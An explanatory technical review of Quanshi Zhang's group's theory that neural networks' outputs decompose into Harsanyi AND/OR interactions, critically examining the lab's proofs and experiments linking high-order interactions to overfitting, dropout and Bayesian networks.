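# How Zhang Quanshi's lab explains dropout, generalization and overfitting through interactions

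## What an interaction is and how it is measured

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University studies how to explain what neural networks have learned. Its central claim is that a network's output on one input is a sum of "interactions", numerical effects that appear only when particular parts of the input are present together. The group argues that interactions among many parts carry over poorly to new data, and that a network overfits as it learns them.

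The lab has developed this theory over six years. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020) argued in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, published at ICLR 2021, that dropout works by weakening interactions. A paper on Bayesian neural networks followed at ICML 2023 and one on generalization at AAAI 2024. In May 2024, Zhang, Lin and colleagues described how interactions change during training in *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*. Ren, Zhang and colleagues offered a mathematical account of the same pattern in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (NeurIPS 2024). The newest general statement of the theory is *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, August 2026).

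A network overfits when it learns patterns from its training samples, including accidents and errors, that do not hold for new samples. The usual symptom is a gap between the test loss and the training loss, where loss is the error that training tries to reduce. Dropout, a common remedy, sets randomly chosen units of the network to zero at each training step. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues thought this kept units from depending too closely on one another. Later researchers interpreted it as a kind of data augmentation or as approximate Bayesian inference. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution in place of each weight. In the version relevant here, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution, so the network uses slightly different weights each time it runs.

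### The Harsanyi interaction

The measurement starts by dividing an input into n input variables, such as patches of an image, words of a sentence or columns of a table. The researchers then mask some of them, which means replacing them with a baseline value that should carry no information, and record the output. Let v(x_T) be the output when only the variables in the set T keep their real values. For a classifier, v is usually the log-odds of the true class, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The interaction among a set S of variables is

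I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The order of an interaction is the number of variables in S, written |S|, and the lab treats it as a measure of complexity. The formula comes from John Harsanyi's 1963 work on bargaining, where the variables are players in a game and the output is what a coalition of them can earn.

For example, suppose a toy network with two input variables outputs 0 when both are masked, 1 when only one is masked and 3 when neither is masked. Each variable by itself has an interaction of 1 − 0 = 1. The pair has an interaction of 3 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 1, the part of the output that neither variable supplies alone. The three interactions add up to the unmasked output of 3. The same adding and subtracting gives the interactions of larger sets, and an interaction of order k needs 2^k outputs.

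In the May 2024 preprint, Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the sentence "it was raining cats and dogs outside". The words "raining", "cats", "and" and "dogs" together push a language model towards the meaning of heavy rain, and masking any one of the four removes the effect.

### Baselines, and why there are about ten variables

The measured interactions depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a masked variable. The toy network could be the function x₁x₂ − 1, applied to the input (2, 2). With a baseline of 1, it gives the outputs 0, 1, 1 and 3. With a baseline of 0, it gives −1, −1, −1 and 3, so the single variables have no effect and the pair has an interaction of 4. Changing only the baseline has moved the network's interactions to a higher order. This is a concern for research that infers overfitting from the distribution of orders.

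The lab has used different baselines. In the dropout paper the variables are often units inside the network, whose values are usually non-negative at that point, and Zhang and colleagues set their baseline to zero. In the 2024 preprint the usual baseline is a variable's mean over different samples. By August 2026 Zhang and colleagues were masking image patches in an early layer of the network, replacing word embeddings with a fixed embedding that represents no information, and moving the points of a masked part of a 3D shape to the shape's centre. An earlier lab paper on choosing baselines, *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), uses the sparsity of interactions to define the best one, so sparsity measured with such a baseline is partly a result of how the baseline was chosen.

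Computing every interaction among n variables takes 2^n runs of the network, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about 34 million for 25, so the experiments mostly use about ten. In the NeurIPS paper, Ren and colleagues picked ten image patches at random. In the 2026 work, the researchers divided each image's feature map into 25 blocks, used the ten with the strongest average activation as variables, and left the rest unmasked throughout. For language models, Ren, Gao and colleagues masked ten meaningful words per sentence and kept the others in place (*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, 2024).

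An interaction's order therefore depends on the units chosen. An intricate pattern that fits inside one patch counts as order one, the simplest kind. Ren, Gao and their co-authors varied the patch size on images of handwritten digits from 3×3 to 7×7 pixels and found interactions about equally sparse. This suggests that sparsity does not depend much on patch size, but it does not test whether a pattern keeps its order, or its rank in complexity, when the units change.

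### OR interactions and the sparsest split

Harsanyi's formula captures AND relations, in which every variable of the set must be present. Much of what a classifier does looks more like OR. In "the movie is disappointing and uninspiring", either adjective is enough to signal a bad review. Expressing an OR of two variables with AND interactions alone takes three interactions: +1 for each variable and −1 for the pair, to correct for double counting. An OR of ten variables is still a simple rule, but it becomes 1,023 interactions, of every order up to ten. Ren and colleagues list this among the cases where sparsity fails, and give the example of recognizing the sky from any one of many blue patches.

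The later papers use both kinds for this reason. The OR interaction is a mirror image of the first formula:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(x_{N∖T}), summed over all subsets T of S,

where x_{N∖T} is the input with the variables in T masked and all others present. Someone still has to decide how much of each output belongs to AND and how much to OR. In the NeurIPS paper Ren and colleagues give the AND part 0.5·v(x_T) + γ_T and the OR part 0.5·v(x_T) − γ_T, with one adjustable number γ_T for each masked input. They then choose these numbers to make the sum of the absolute values of all interactions as small as possible. Minimizing such a sum tends to leave a few large interactions and push the rest towards zero.

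The same optimization usually also removes some noise. If each output contains independent noise with variance σ², an interaction of order k contains noise with variance 2^k·σ², or 1,024 times σ² at order ten. The measurement is therefore most fragile at high orders, which is where the lab looks for overfitting. For the ICLR 2024 proof, the researchers let each output shift by up to 4% of the difference between the unmasked and the fully masked output; in the NeurIPS paper the limit is 2%. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) still uses the same split and kind of correction.

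A further problem, which the lab itself found, is that the split into AND and OR interactions is ambiguous. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave a five-variable function that can be written either with three AND interactions and one OR, or with six ANDs. They also ran the sparsest-split procedure twice on the same BERT language model and the same sentence, from different starting values, and kept the 100 strongest interactions of each kind. The two sets typically overlapped by only 21%.

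Their remedy was to extract interactions jointly from several networks trained for the same task. For each set of variables, the procedure penalizes only the strongest interaction among the networks, so an interaction that they share adds no more to the penalty than one that a single network has. This does find more shared interactions, but a method that favors them will tend to. The 21% figure is for individual sets of variables. The total strength of interactions at each order, which the work on overfitting relies on, may be more stable.

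### The pairwise interaction in the dropout paper

The dropout paper uses a different measure. Zhang and colleagues asked how much two variables i and j contribute jointly beyond what they contribute separately; their example is "green" and "hand" in "he is a green hand", meaning a novice. Let S be a set of other variables left unmasked, the context, and let f be the output with only the listed variables present. The pairwise effect in that context is

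Δ(S, i, j) = f(S∪{i,j}) − f(S∪{i}) − f(S∪{j}) + f(S).

They average this over all contexts with the same number of variables, and then over every context size from 0 to n−2. The result is the Shapley interaction index, a standard quantity in game theory. The dropout paper calls the size of the context its "order", which is easy to confuse with the order of a Harsanyi interaction.

Ren and colleagues prove in their appendix that the pairwise effect of i and j in a given context is the sum of the Harsanyi interactions of all sets made of i, j and any part of the context. For example, suppose the toy network has a third variable whose only effect is to add 2 to the output when all three variables are present. The pairwise effect of the first two is still 1 when the third is masked. When the third is unmasked, the effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, which is the pair's own interaction of 1 plus the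 three-way interaction of 2.

A pairwise interaction with a large context combines Harsanyi interactions of low and high order. With ten variables and the other eight as context, it is the sum of 256 Harsanyi interactions, including one of order two, eight of order three, 70 of order six and one of order ten. In the average over all contexts, a Harsanyi interaction of order k has weight 1/(k−1), so each low-order interaction counts for more than each high-order one. Evidence that dropout weakens pairwise interactions therefore does not by itself show that it weakens high-order interactions in particular.

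### Are interactions faithful to the network?

The lab's case begins with a property it calls universal matching. For each of the 2^n ways to mask an input with n variables, the network's output equals its output on the fully masked input plus the sum of all interactions among the unmasked variables. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that Harsanyi's formula is the only one with this property.

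Both results are correct, but neither is evidence about neural networks. The formula converts 2^n outputs into 2^n interactions without losing information, much as running totals determine the individual entries, and it works equally well for an untrained network or a table of random numbers. The match also covers only masked versions of a single input. As Chen and colleagues note, once OR interactions are included, the match holds for every possible split of the output between AND and OR interactions, so matching can't be used to tell a good split from a bad one.

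The empirical finding is that interactions in trained networks are mostly sparse, whereas random outputs would make nearly all possible interactions sizable. Ren and colleagues tested three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) on sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset, and counted an interaction as salient if its absolute effect exceeded 5% of the strongest one. On average, 29 to 51 of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient. They had discarded sentences on which a model was unsure or predicted a word like "the", which may make the interactions look somewhat sparser than they are.

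In August 2026 Zhang and colleagues reported that image, language and 3D-shape models had, on average, between 10 and 79 salient interactions per sample, out of 1,024 or 2,048 candidates. The 100 strongest interactions, plus a constant, compressed about a thousand outputs, reproducing them on all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997. The fitting procedure searches for sparse solutions but is not guaranteed to find one this good.

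#### The sparsity theorem

The ICLR 2024 proof derives sparsity from three conditions:

- There are no interactions above some order M, where M is smaller than n.
- The average output over all inputs with m unmasked variables does not fall as m grows.
- Masking does not destroy the output too quickly. With m′ variables unmasked, the average is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m unmasked, for some positive constant p.

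The average output here is the gain over the fully masked input. Under these conditions, the number of salient interactions of any one order has an upper bound that grows roughly as n^(p+δ) divided by both the salience threshold and the share of interaction strength left after positive and negative effects cancel. Here δ is a correction term. If the effects cancel almost completely, the bound is far weaker. On the three language models, the bound was 184 to 293 interactions, about six or seven times the real counts. The average output rose as the conditions require in 85% to 90% of sentences. The remaining sentences had more salient interactions, 43 to 80 on average, which is still sparse.

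Unlike the theorem's other conditions, the cut-off at order M is awkward for a study of overfitting, because it assumes away the high-order interactions through which overfitting is studied. Ren and colleagues defend it by arguing that an interaction among, say, 100 variables would be an overfitted pattern of a kind that networks do not commonly learn. In the NeurIPS paper Ren and colleagues repeat the condition and the defence, but they also write that a fully trained network probably contains some high-order interactions, which they identify with overfitting. The conflict is milder in practice, because the tests set M = 9 with n = 10 and so exclude only the interaction among all ten variables. However, this also means that the condition restricts the network very little.

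In the 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues drop the cut-off and assume that the average output rises with the number of unmasked variables and that it does so smoothly, with a second difference no larger than a constant divided by n. These assumptions are cleaner, but the argument relies more on simulation. They sample 10,000 artificial sequences that meet both criteria, compute a bound for each and report the 95th percentile. They also measure, rather than derive, the share of strength that remains after cancellation, which averages 0.38 in language models and 0.25 in image models.

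The lab's papers also give different growth rates for the number of salient interactions. The exponent is 0.9 to 1.2 in the May 2024 preprint and 1.9 to 2.2 in the NeurIPS paper. Both cite the ICLR 2024 proof for their range, but the proof contains neither. Its exponent is p + δ, where p is about 0.9 to 1.5 in the language-model experiments and δ has only an upper limit. When n is 10, n^1.2 is about 16 and n^1.9 is about 79. Experiments that keep n near ten cannot establish a growth rate, so the direct counts are a better guide to how many salient interactions there are.

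Sparsity depends on the task, too. Ren and colleagues trained a small network to tell whether a string of ten binary digits contains an odd number of 1s. It classified all its training samples correctly, but p was between 9.9 and 19.7, far too large for the theorem to guarantee sparsity.

### Objections and the lab's answers

The outside criticism the lab takes up is mostly about post-hoc explanation in general, meaning any attempt to explain a finished black-box model. In the NeurIPS paper, Ren and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who warned in 2019 that inaccurate explanations of this kind do harm in high-stakes decisions, and Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who in 2021 called their use in medical decisions a false hope. The lab answers with matching and sparsity, which is a fair reply on accuracy, at least for masked inputs, but leaves open whether the network arrives at its output in anything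 like the way the interactions suggest. Ren and colleagues themselves argue against other people's surrogate models on the ground that two models can agree in their outputs and still use different inference patterns.

An interaction also describes the behaviour of the network as a whole and has no location inside it, unlike the neurons and circuits that researchers in mechanistic interpretability study. Zhang and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the same interactions recur across samples and models. In 50 face images with nine facial parts as variables, the 100 most frequent interactions covered, on average, 83% of the salient interactions in an image. For 3D motorbikes the figure was 69%. But nine variables form only 45 sets of one or two, which gives 90 interactions when AND and OR are counted separately, so a list of 100 could include all the simplest ones. The high coverage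 may mean little more than that most salient interactions are simple.

The lab has itself acknowledged limits to this approach. Chen and colleagues wrote that matching is not the ultimate guarantee of faithfulness, and declined to treat interactions from the earlier extraction methods as faithful primitives of a network. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), a preprint version of the sparsity proof, lists how to use interactions to tell memorization from logical reasoning as an open problem. In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues accepted that AND and OR interactions "are not the only possible representation" of what a network has learned, and that they are not fully equivalent to the function it computes. On that view, an interaction describes how the output responds to masking. The claims about overfitting could still hold under this weaker view,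 since they need only a reliable link between an interaction's order and how well it generalizes to new data.

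## Mathematical arguments and what they assume

The lab has three mathematical arguments for why training should favour low-order interactions, covering dropout, Bayesian neural networks and the sequence in which an ordinary network learns. All three rely on the idea that random disturbance does more damage to interactions that need more variables. None of them involves test data. At most they show that noise suppresses or delays high-order interactions, so experiments are needed to show that the high-order interactions are the overfitted ones.

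### Dropout

In the dropout paper, Zhang and colleagues start from the pairwise interaction of two units, i and j, in a context of s other units. It is a sum of components, the Harsanyi interactions of i and j with each set T of context units. Dropout then removes part of the context and leaves r units. A component that needs q context units survives only if dropout keeps all q of them, so the surviving share of such components is

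C(r, q) / C(s, q),

where C(r, q) is the number of ways to choose q units from r. If four of eight context units remain, half of the components with q = 1 survive, 21% of those with q = 2 and 7% of those with q = 3. Averaged over the random number of units that dropout keeps, the share is p^q at keep rate p. For p = 0.5 this gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. (These figures follow from the formula but are not in the paper.) This part of the argument is exact and assumes nothing about the network.

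Zhang and colleagues also conclude that dropout shrinks the pairwise interaction as a whole, assuming that most of its components have the same sign. A counterexample, again not theirs, shows why they need this assumption. Suppose one component needs no context and equals 1, and another needs one context unit and equals −1. Without dropout they sum to 0. With dropout at p = 0.5 the average sum is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so dropout has increased the interaction.

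Even a simple OR among three variables produces such a case, with the signs reversed, since the pair has an interaction of −1 and the triple has +1. Cancellation also seems to be common in trained networks. In the lab's August 2026 measurements, it removed well over half of the interaction strength on average. Those measurements concern words and image patches, not hidden units, but they give little reason to expect matching signs.

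A bigger gap is that the proof does not cover how training with dropout changes the network's components. The inequality compares two evaluations of one fixed function, so the components are the same on both sides and only the number of units present differs. A network trained with dropout has different components, and it could, for instance, learn to strengthen the patterns that dropout keeps interrupting.

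Zhang and colleagues offer a link to training through the Banzhaf interaction, an older game-theoretic measure that averages the pairwise effect over all contexts with equal weight. At a keep rate of 0.5, dropout also samples every context equally often. They argue that the network is therefore trained on the patterns that matter most for this measure and learns them reliably. This is plausible, but it concerns how smoothly a network learns these patterns and does not show that they become weaker.

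#### An independent analysis

Outside the lab, Lengerich, Xing and Caruana reached a similar result at about the same time in *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020; final version at AISTATS 2022). They define an interaction differently, as the part of the variation in a function's output, over a whole data distribution, that a group of variables explains and no smaller group can. This definition needs no baseline, which removes one of the worries about the lab's measure.

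Lengerich and colleagues prove that randomly setting inputs to zero multiplies the average contribution of a k-variable interaction by p^k. This is exact for products such as x₁x₂x₃ and includes a correction term otherwise. Here k counts every variable, whereas the lab's q leaves out i and j, which the lab's proof assumes are present. This theorem, too, is about a fixed function. But Lengerich and colleagues also show that the expected gradient, the signal that updates the weights, shrinks by the same factor. In effect, a four-way interaction is learned at a sixteenth of the normal rate when p = 0.5. This is closer to an account of training, though it describes single updates and not the result of many.

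They describe this decay as balancing the growing number of possible interactions. The balance is only rough. With 25 variables and p = 0.5, the number of possible interactions times the learning rate still rises up to order 8; without dropout it would peak at orders 12 and 13. (This calculation is not in their paper.)

Dropout usually acts on a hidden layer. In that case, k counts hidden units, and a single hidden unit may already combine many image patches. Penalizing interactions among hidden units therefore does not necessarily penalize the high-order interactions among patches that the lab measures in its later papers.

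Lengerich and colleagues tested the idea on small networks and used decision trees of increasing depth to separate interactions by order. When they trained the networks on pure noise (1,500 samples with 25 features and random targets), every interaction the networks learned was spurious. Dropout reduced these interactions overall, and high-order ones the most. Weight decay and early stopping did not have this stronger effect on high-order interactions, although early stopping worked better when combined with dropout.

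Two of their experiments suggest that high-order interactions are not always a sign of overfitting. In the first, they added a class to a document-classification dataset that was correct only when k new features all exceeded 0.5, which made a k-way interaction useful. The best dropout rate fell from 0.375 for k = 1 to 0.25 for k = 2 and 0.125 for k = 3. In the second, they used New York bicycle-hire data, where demand depends on combinations of hour, day and week, and the best dropout rate was zero. The lab's paper on Bayesian networks cites this work as proof that high-order interactions generalize poorly. However, the theorem is about how much dropout shrinks these interactions, and the experiments suggest that whether they generalize depends on the data.

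### Bayesian networks

*Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (Ren, Deng et al., 2023) argues that randomness in the weights makes high-order interactions hard to learn. The argument covers only networks with independent Gaussian weights and explicitly excludes dropout used as approximate Bayesian inference, so it does not provide a second proof about dropout.

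#### Replacing weight noise with input noise

Random weights are hard to analyse, so the researchers fix each of the Bayesian network's weights at its mean and instead add Gaussian noise to the inputs and lower-layer features. They fit the amount of noise one layer at a time, to make each layer's features follow the same distribution as in the original Bayesian network.

On two image and two tabular datasets, the mismatch in the last layer was between 0.06 and 0.16, compared with 4.5 to 21.4 for a baseline distribution. These figures are KL divergences, which measure how far one distribution is from another. The baseline is easy to beat because it gives every feature the same mean and variance. The fitting procedure also approximates the features as Gaussian and ignores dependence between them. An interaction's variance depends on how the outputs it combines vary together, so a good match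 on separate features does not guarantee a good match on interactions.

#### How variance grows with order

The next step is a theorem about noise on the inputs, whose proof, Ren and colleagues write, takes its inspiration from an early version of the lab's AAAI 2024 paper on generalization. They expand the network's output as a Taylor series around the fully masked input and keep only the simplest term for each set S. That term is a product with one factor per variable. Masking moves each variable by a fixed distance τ, so each factor equals 1 without noise. Independent noise with standard deviation σ gives each factor a variance of (σ/τ)². Multiplying the factors gives

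Var[I(S)] = U² · ((1 + (σ/τ)²)^|S| − 1),

where U is the interaction without noise. The paper describes this as exponential growth with order. Whether it looks exponential depends on the ratio σ/τ, as a calculation that the paper does not make shows:

| σ/τ | Variance factor at order 1 | Variance factor at order 10 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 8.3 | 33 times |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.105 | 10.5 times |

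At a ratio of 0.1, which the paper's own noise test used (σ = 0.05, τ = 0.5), the growth is almost proportional to order. Yet Ren and colleagues report that the variance they measured in that test rose exponentially. If so, something outside the formula probably produced most of the rise, possibly the measurement itself, which is most fragile at high orders.

A more general theorem in the paper allows higher powers of each variable, but it guarantees little growth in variance. If an added variable enters linearly, the theorem guarantees only that the variance increases. If the variable enters squared, the theorem guarantees that the variance grows by a factor of at least 1.02 at σ/τ = 0.1.

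The Taylor series is another weak point, because it treats the network as a smooth function whose derivatives at one point determine its output everywhere. The paper describes networks with ReLU units, which make the function piecewise linear up to its final layer, so derivatives at the masked input do not capture bends elsewhere.

The instability has better support than the formula, because the researchers also tested it without the substitute network or the Taylor series. They drew weights directly from trained Bayesian networks and again found that variance rose steeply with order.

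#### From unstable to hard to learn

Ren and colleagues connect instability with learning through a regression in which the network must produce one target value for one input, as a weighted sum of interactions whose activations fluctuate with the noise. The least-squares solution gives each interaction a weight proportional to the mean of its activation divided by its variance. With the formula above, an order-10 interaction would get about a tenth of the weight of an order-1 interaction at σ/τ = 0.1, and about a thirty-third at σ/τ = 0.5.

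The derivation assumes that different interactions fluctuate independently. The justification given is that two sets of variables usually overlap little. The image experiments used 12 patches, so two randomly chosen sets of six share three patches on average, and two sets of seven share at least two. The assumption is therefore least accurate for high-order interactions.

The regression also treats all interactions as interchangeable sources of the target value, so its solution favors the steadiest ones. Real tasks don't always offer a simple substitute. For example, no low-order pattern reveals whether a string of digits contains an odd number of 1s. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that if a task requires complex interactions, the Bayesian network has to reduce its weight uncertainty to some extent. Their argument therefore supports only a preference for simple interactions, and its strength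 depends on the task.

### The two phases of training

The NeurIPS paper applies similar reasoning to ordinary training, to explain why networks first lose their initial middle- and high-order interactions and later learn interactions of increasing order. Ren and colleagues model this as regression onto the final network. For one input, the targets are the final network's outputs on all 2^n masked versions of that input. The regression fits these outputs as sums of interactions, but noise disturbs the activation of each interaction T, with variance 2^|T|·σ². The noise level σ² represents randomness in the weights, which the researchers assume shrinks during training.

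Their loss is equivalent to minimizing

average over S of (y_S − Σ w_T)² + σ² · Σ 2^|T| · w_T²,

where y_S is the final network's output with the variables in S unmasked, the first inner sum covers all subsets T of S, and the second covers every T. This is ridge regression, a standard method that penalizes large weights, with a penalty that doubles for each added variable. At σ² = 0 the solution is the final network itself.

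The table gives the solution at four noise levels for the toy network from the previous section, in which both variables and their pair each have an interaction of 1. It also gives the solution for a variant whose final network contains only the pair. Neither example is in the paper.

| Noise σ² | Toy network: each variable | Toy network: pair | Pair only: each variable | Pair only: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
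| 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the toy network, the pair starts at less than half the strength of a single variable and catches up as the noise falls, which reproduces the second phase on a small scale. In the variant, the single variables have no effect in the final network, but the model gives them weight for a while because they are a simple approximation to the pair. The regression therefore predicts low-order interactions that appear and later vanish. Researchers could look for these in real networks, and finding them would be more informative than another match to the overall pattern.

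#### Where the penalty comes from

The result depends heavily on the noise assumption. The researchers motivate it with a lemma on how independent noise in the outputs builds up in high-order interactions, the same doubling that makes these interactions hard to measure. They then assume that the noise in different interactions is independent, but under the lemma it is correlated, because interactions share outputs. In the toy network, the correlation between the noise in the pair and the noise in either single variable is −0.71.

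A subtler problem is that the lemma does not imply the doubling penalty. In the lemma, the noise that an interaction adds to the output has the same size whatever the interaction's weight. Taken literally, that noise adds only a constant to the loss, so it would penalize no interaction, and the solution would be the final network at every noise level. The penalty appears only because the researchers then fix the variance of the activation, so that a larger weight amplifies the noise. They justify this with earlier experiments in which the variance of activations grew exponentially with order. The doubling penalty is therefore a reasonable modelling choice with some empirical support.

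#### What the paper proves and what it computes

Ren and colleagues prove the formula for the solution. They also prove that all interactions of the same order are equally easy to learn, if ease is measured by the norm of the row of numbers that converts the final network's interactions into the current estimate of a given interaction.

Proposition 1, the central claim about the second phase, is that this length is greater for low orders than for high ones, and that the ratio falls steadily as the noise shrinks. The paper doesn't prove this. The researchers computed the ratio for neighbouring orders, for several numbers of variables and a range of noise levels, and found that it behaved as stated. This is good evidence for the sizes they tried, but it isn't a proof, although the paper describes the two-phase dynamics as proved. The proposition also describes only a general tendency. As the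 pair-only example shows, the strength of a particular interaction at a given moment also depends on the final network's other interactions.

The first phase has less mathematical support. The May 2024 preprint derives the initial distribution of interactions, in which middle orders dominate. The NeurIPS paper describes the first phase as a move from these random interactions to the regression solution under strong noise, but gives no equation for the path between the two.

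The theory also does not distinguish useful interactions from overfitted ones. Its target is whatever the final network contains, and Ren and colleagues note that this probably includes overfitted patterns. The theorem concerns the order of learning and has no bearing on test performance. The model would predict that the network learns a high-order interaction late even if that interaction were real and generalized perfectly.

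#### The fit to real networks

The researchers compared the model's predictions with measurements from image classifiers (AlexNet and VGG), two small BERT language models and a network for 3D shapes. They extracted the salient interactions of each fully trained network, used them as the target, and computed how interaction strength should be distributed over orders at earlier epochs. The predicted and measured distributions look much alike in their plots.

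This support is weaker than it sounds because the model receives the end point as an input, and the researchers chose the value of σ² that gave the best match at every earlier epoch. They also compared only the relative strength of each order, not its absolute size. With one adjustable number per epoch, a family of curves that shifts gradually from low orders towards the final distribution can fit many training runs that move in that direction. The fit does show that one number can describe each stage fairly well, and that the chosen values fall during training, as the theory requires. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how σ² relates to the training process. A stricter test would measure the noise in the weights independently and use it to predict when high-order interactions appear.

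## Experiments that change the training

The lab's best evidence about cause and effect comes from experiments that change one part of training, such as dropout, the labels or the randomness of the weights, and then measure interactions or accuracy. Most use small image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG and ResNet) and small datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet) and faces (CelebA).

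### Dropout on and off

For the dropout paper, Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet and three VGG networks on CIFAR-10, with and without dropout at a rate of 0.5. They found that pairwise interactions between units in the layer where dropout acts were weaker with dropout. Average strength fell by 61% in AlexNet but by only 13% in VGG-11, and these averages come from ten images. More convincing evidence comes from raising the rate from 0 to 0.9, which weakened the interactions at every step in both networks.

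They also sorted the interactions by context size, meaning the number of other variables left unmasked. In VGG-11 and VGG-19, interactions with small contexts made up most of the total strength. This is consistent with the proof that dropout weakens large patterns most, because the proof concerns the share of strength lost, while the measurement concerns totals. For example, if small-context interactions have a total strength of 10 and lose 30% of it, while large-context interactions have a total strength of 1 and lose 80%, dropout removes 3 units from the small-context interactions and 0.8 from the large-context ones.

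Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, also use "order" to mean context size. They prove that the network's output is a weighted sum of pairwise interactions, plus the separate effects of single variables, and that an interaction's weight falls as its context grows. With ten variables, an interaction with no context has nine times the weight of one with all eight other variables present. Small-context interactions are also stronger in these networks.

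However, a small context does not mean a low order in the Harsanyi sense. The appendix to the dropout paper describes a 16-by-16 grid, or 256 variables. Contexts in the smallest band can contain up to 51 other variables, enough for Harsanyi interactions of order 53, whereas the later papers measure about ten variables in all. The experiment therefore can't show which Harsanyi orders dropout weakens. A direct test would be to train networks with and without dropout and compare their Harsanyi interactions order by order. The pure-noise experiment by Lengerich and colleagues came closer to this, but it used a different definition of an interaction.

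### Penalizing interactions directly

If interactions cause overfitting, a penalty on them should improve accuracy on new data. Computing every pairwise interaction during training would cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues penalize a sampled version, which they call the interaction loss:

1. Choose two separate random groups of units in one layer, A and B, each with 5% of the units.
2. Keep a random share of the remaining units as the context S, and set the rest to zero.
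3. Run the layers above with both groups present, with each group alone and with neither.
4. Calculate the pairwise effect Δ from these four outputs, treating each group as a single unit, and add λ·Δ² to the usual loss, averaged over samples of A, B and S. The weight λ sets how strong the penalty is.

If the two groups contribute independently, Δ is zero. The penalty therefore does not penalize the separate effects of single units, and it pushes the upper layers towards simply adding those effects up. Because it covers interactions of every order from two upwards, it tests the lab's original claim that interactions in general lead to overfitting, not the later claim about high-order interactions.

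The researchers trained the networks on 10% of the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet samples and 1% of the CelebA samples, because training on the full datasets caused little overfitting. For Tiny ImageNet, they used only ten classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent, using the best weight for the interaction loss.

| Data | Network | No remedy | Dropout, rate 0.5 | Interaction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
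| CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 66.2 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 61.9 | 60.9 | 66.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 60.8 | 60.9 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 52.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 49.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 33.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-19 | 37.6 | 32.6 | 45.2 |
| CelebA | VGG-13 | 94.6 | 94.6 | 94.9 |
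| CelebA | VGG-16 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| CelebA | ResNet-18 | 92.7 | 92.1 | 93.1 |

Showing the best weight favors the interaction loss, but the loss beat both dropout and no remedy in 51 of the 52 combinations of network and non-zero weight that the paper lists. The exception was AlexNet at the largest weight, with 64.3%. Some of the individual gaps are uncertain. The Tiny ImageNet accuracies are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests a test set of 500 images, and accuracies measured on so few images would have a sampling error of about two percentage points. VGG-16's gain of 9.4 points from the interaction loss is well beyond this error, but its gain of 3.4 points from dropout is not clearly beyond it.

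#### Dropout's own results

Dropout raised accuracy in five of the 11 comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. Zhang and colleagues attribute dropout's poor results in ResNets to a known conflict with batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values inside a network during training. But the largest fall, of five points, was in VGG-19, which is not a ResNet.

VGG-11 was less accurate with dropout than without it at every rate the researchers tried, even though its interactions became weaker each time, so the choice of rate does not explain the pattern either. The position of dropout matters more. In the main comparison, dropout is in an early convolutional layer, and AlexNet's accuracy is 67.5%. Moving dropout to just before the first fully connected layer raises this to 69.4%, close to the 70.0% achieved with the interaction loss, but the same change lowered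 VGG-11's accuracy from 60.9% to 58.1%.

#### Strength and accuracy

For two networks on CIFAR-10, the appendix also lists interaction strength, here in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Setting | AlexNet strength | AlexNet accuracy | VGG-11 strength | VGG-11 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 21.73 | 66.2 | 9.26 | 61.9 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 8.39 | 67.5 | 8.01 | 60.9 |
| Dropout, rate 0.9 | 3.93 | 57.0 | 2.69 | 28.5 |
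| Interaction loss, weight 50 | 1.40 | 69.2 | 0.08 | 63.9 |
| Interaction loss, weight 1000 | 0.23 | 64.3 | 0.01 | 66.3 |

Interaction strength does not determine accuracy by itself. Dropout at a rate of 0.9 ruined VGG-11's accuracy, while the interaction loss made the model's interactions hundreds of times weaker and produced its best result. With BERT on a sentiment task, dropout and a light interaction loss both reached 77.1% accuracy, although interactions were about 140 times stronger with dropout. Weakening interactions can therefore explain only part of dropout's effect on accuracy.

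The interaction loss is better evidence for the lab's view, since it targets interactions and almost always helps. But many kinds of regularization can help when training sets are small, and the experiments compare the loss only with dropout. A network can also reduce Δ² by shrinking all its output scores, which may itself discourage overconfident fitting. A control that penalized only the size of the scores would distinguish this effect from that of penalizing interactions.

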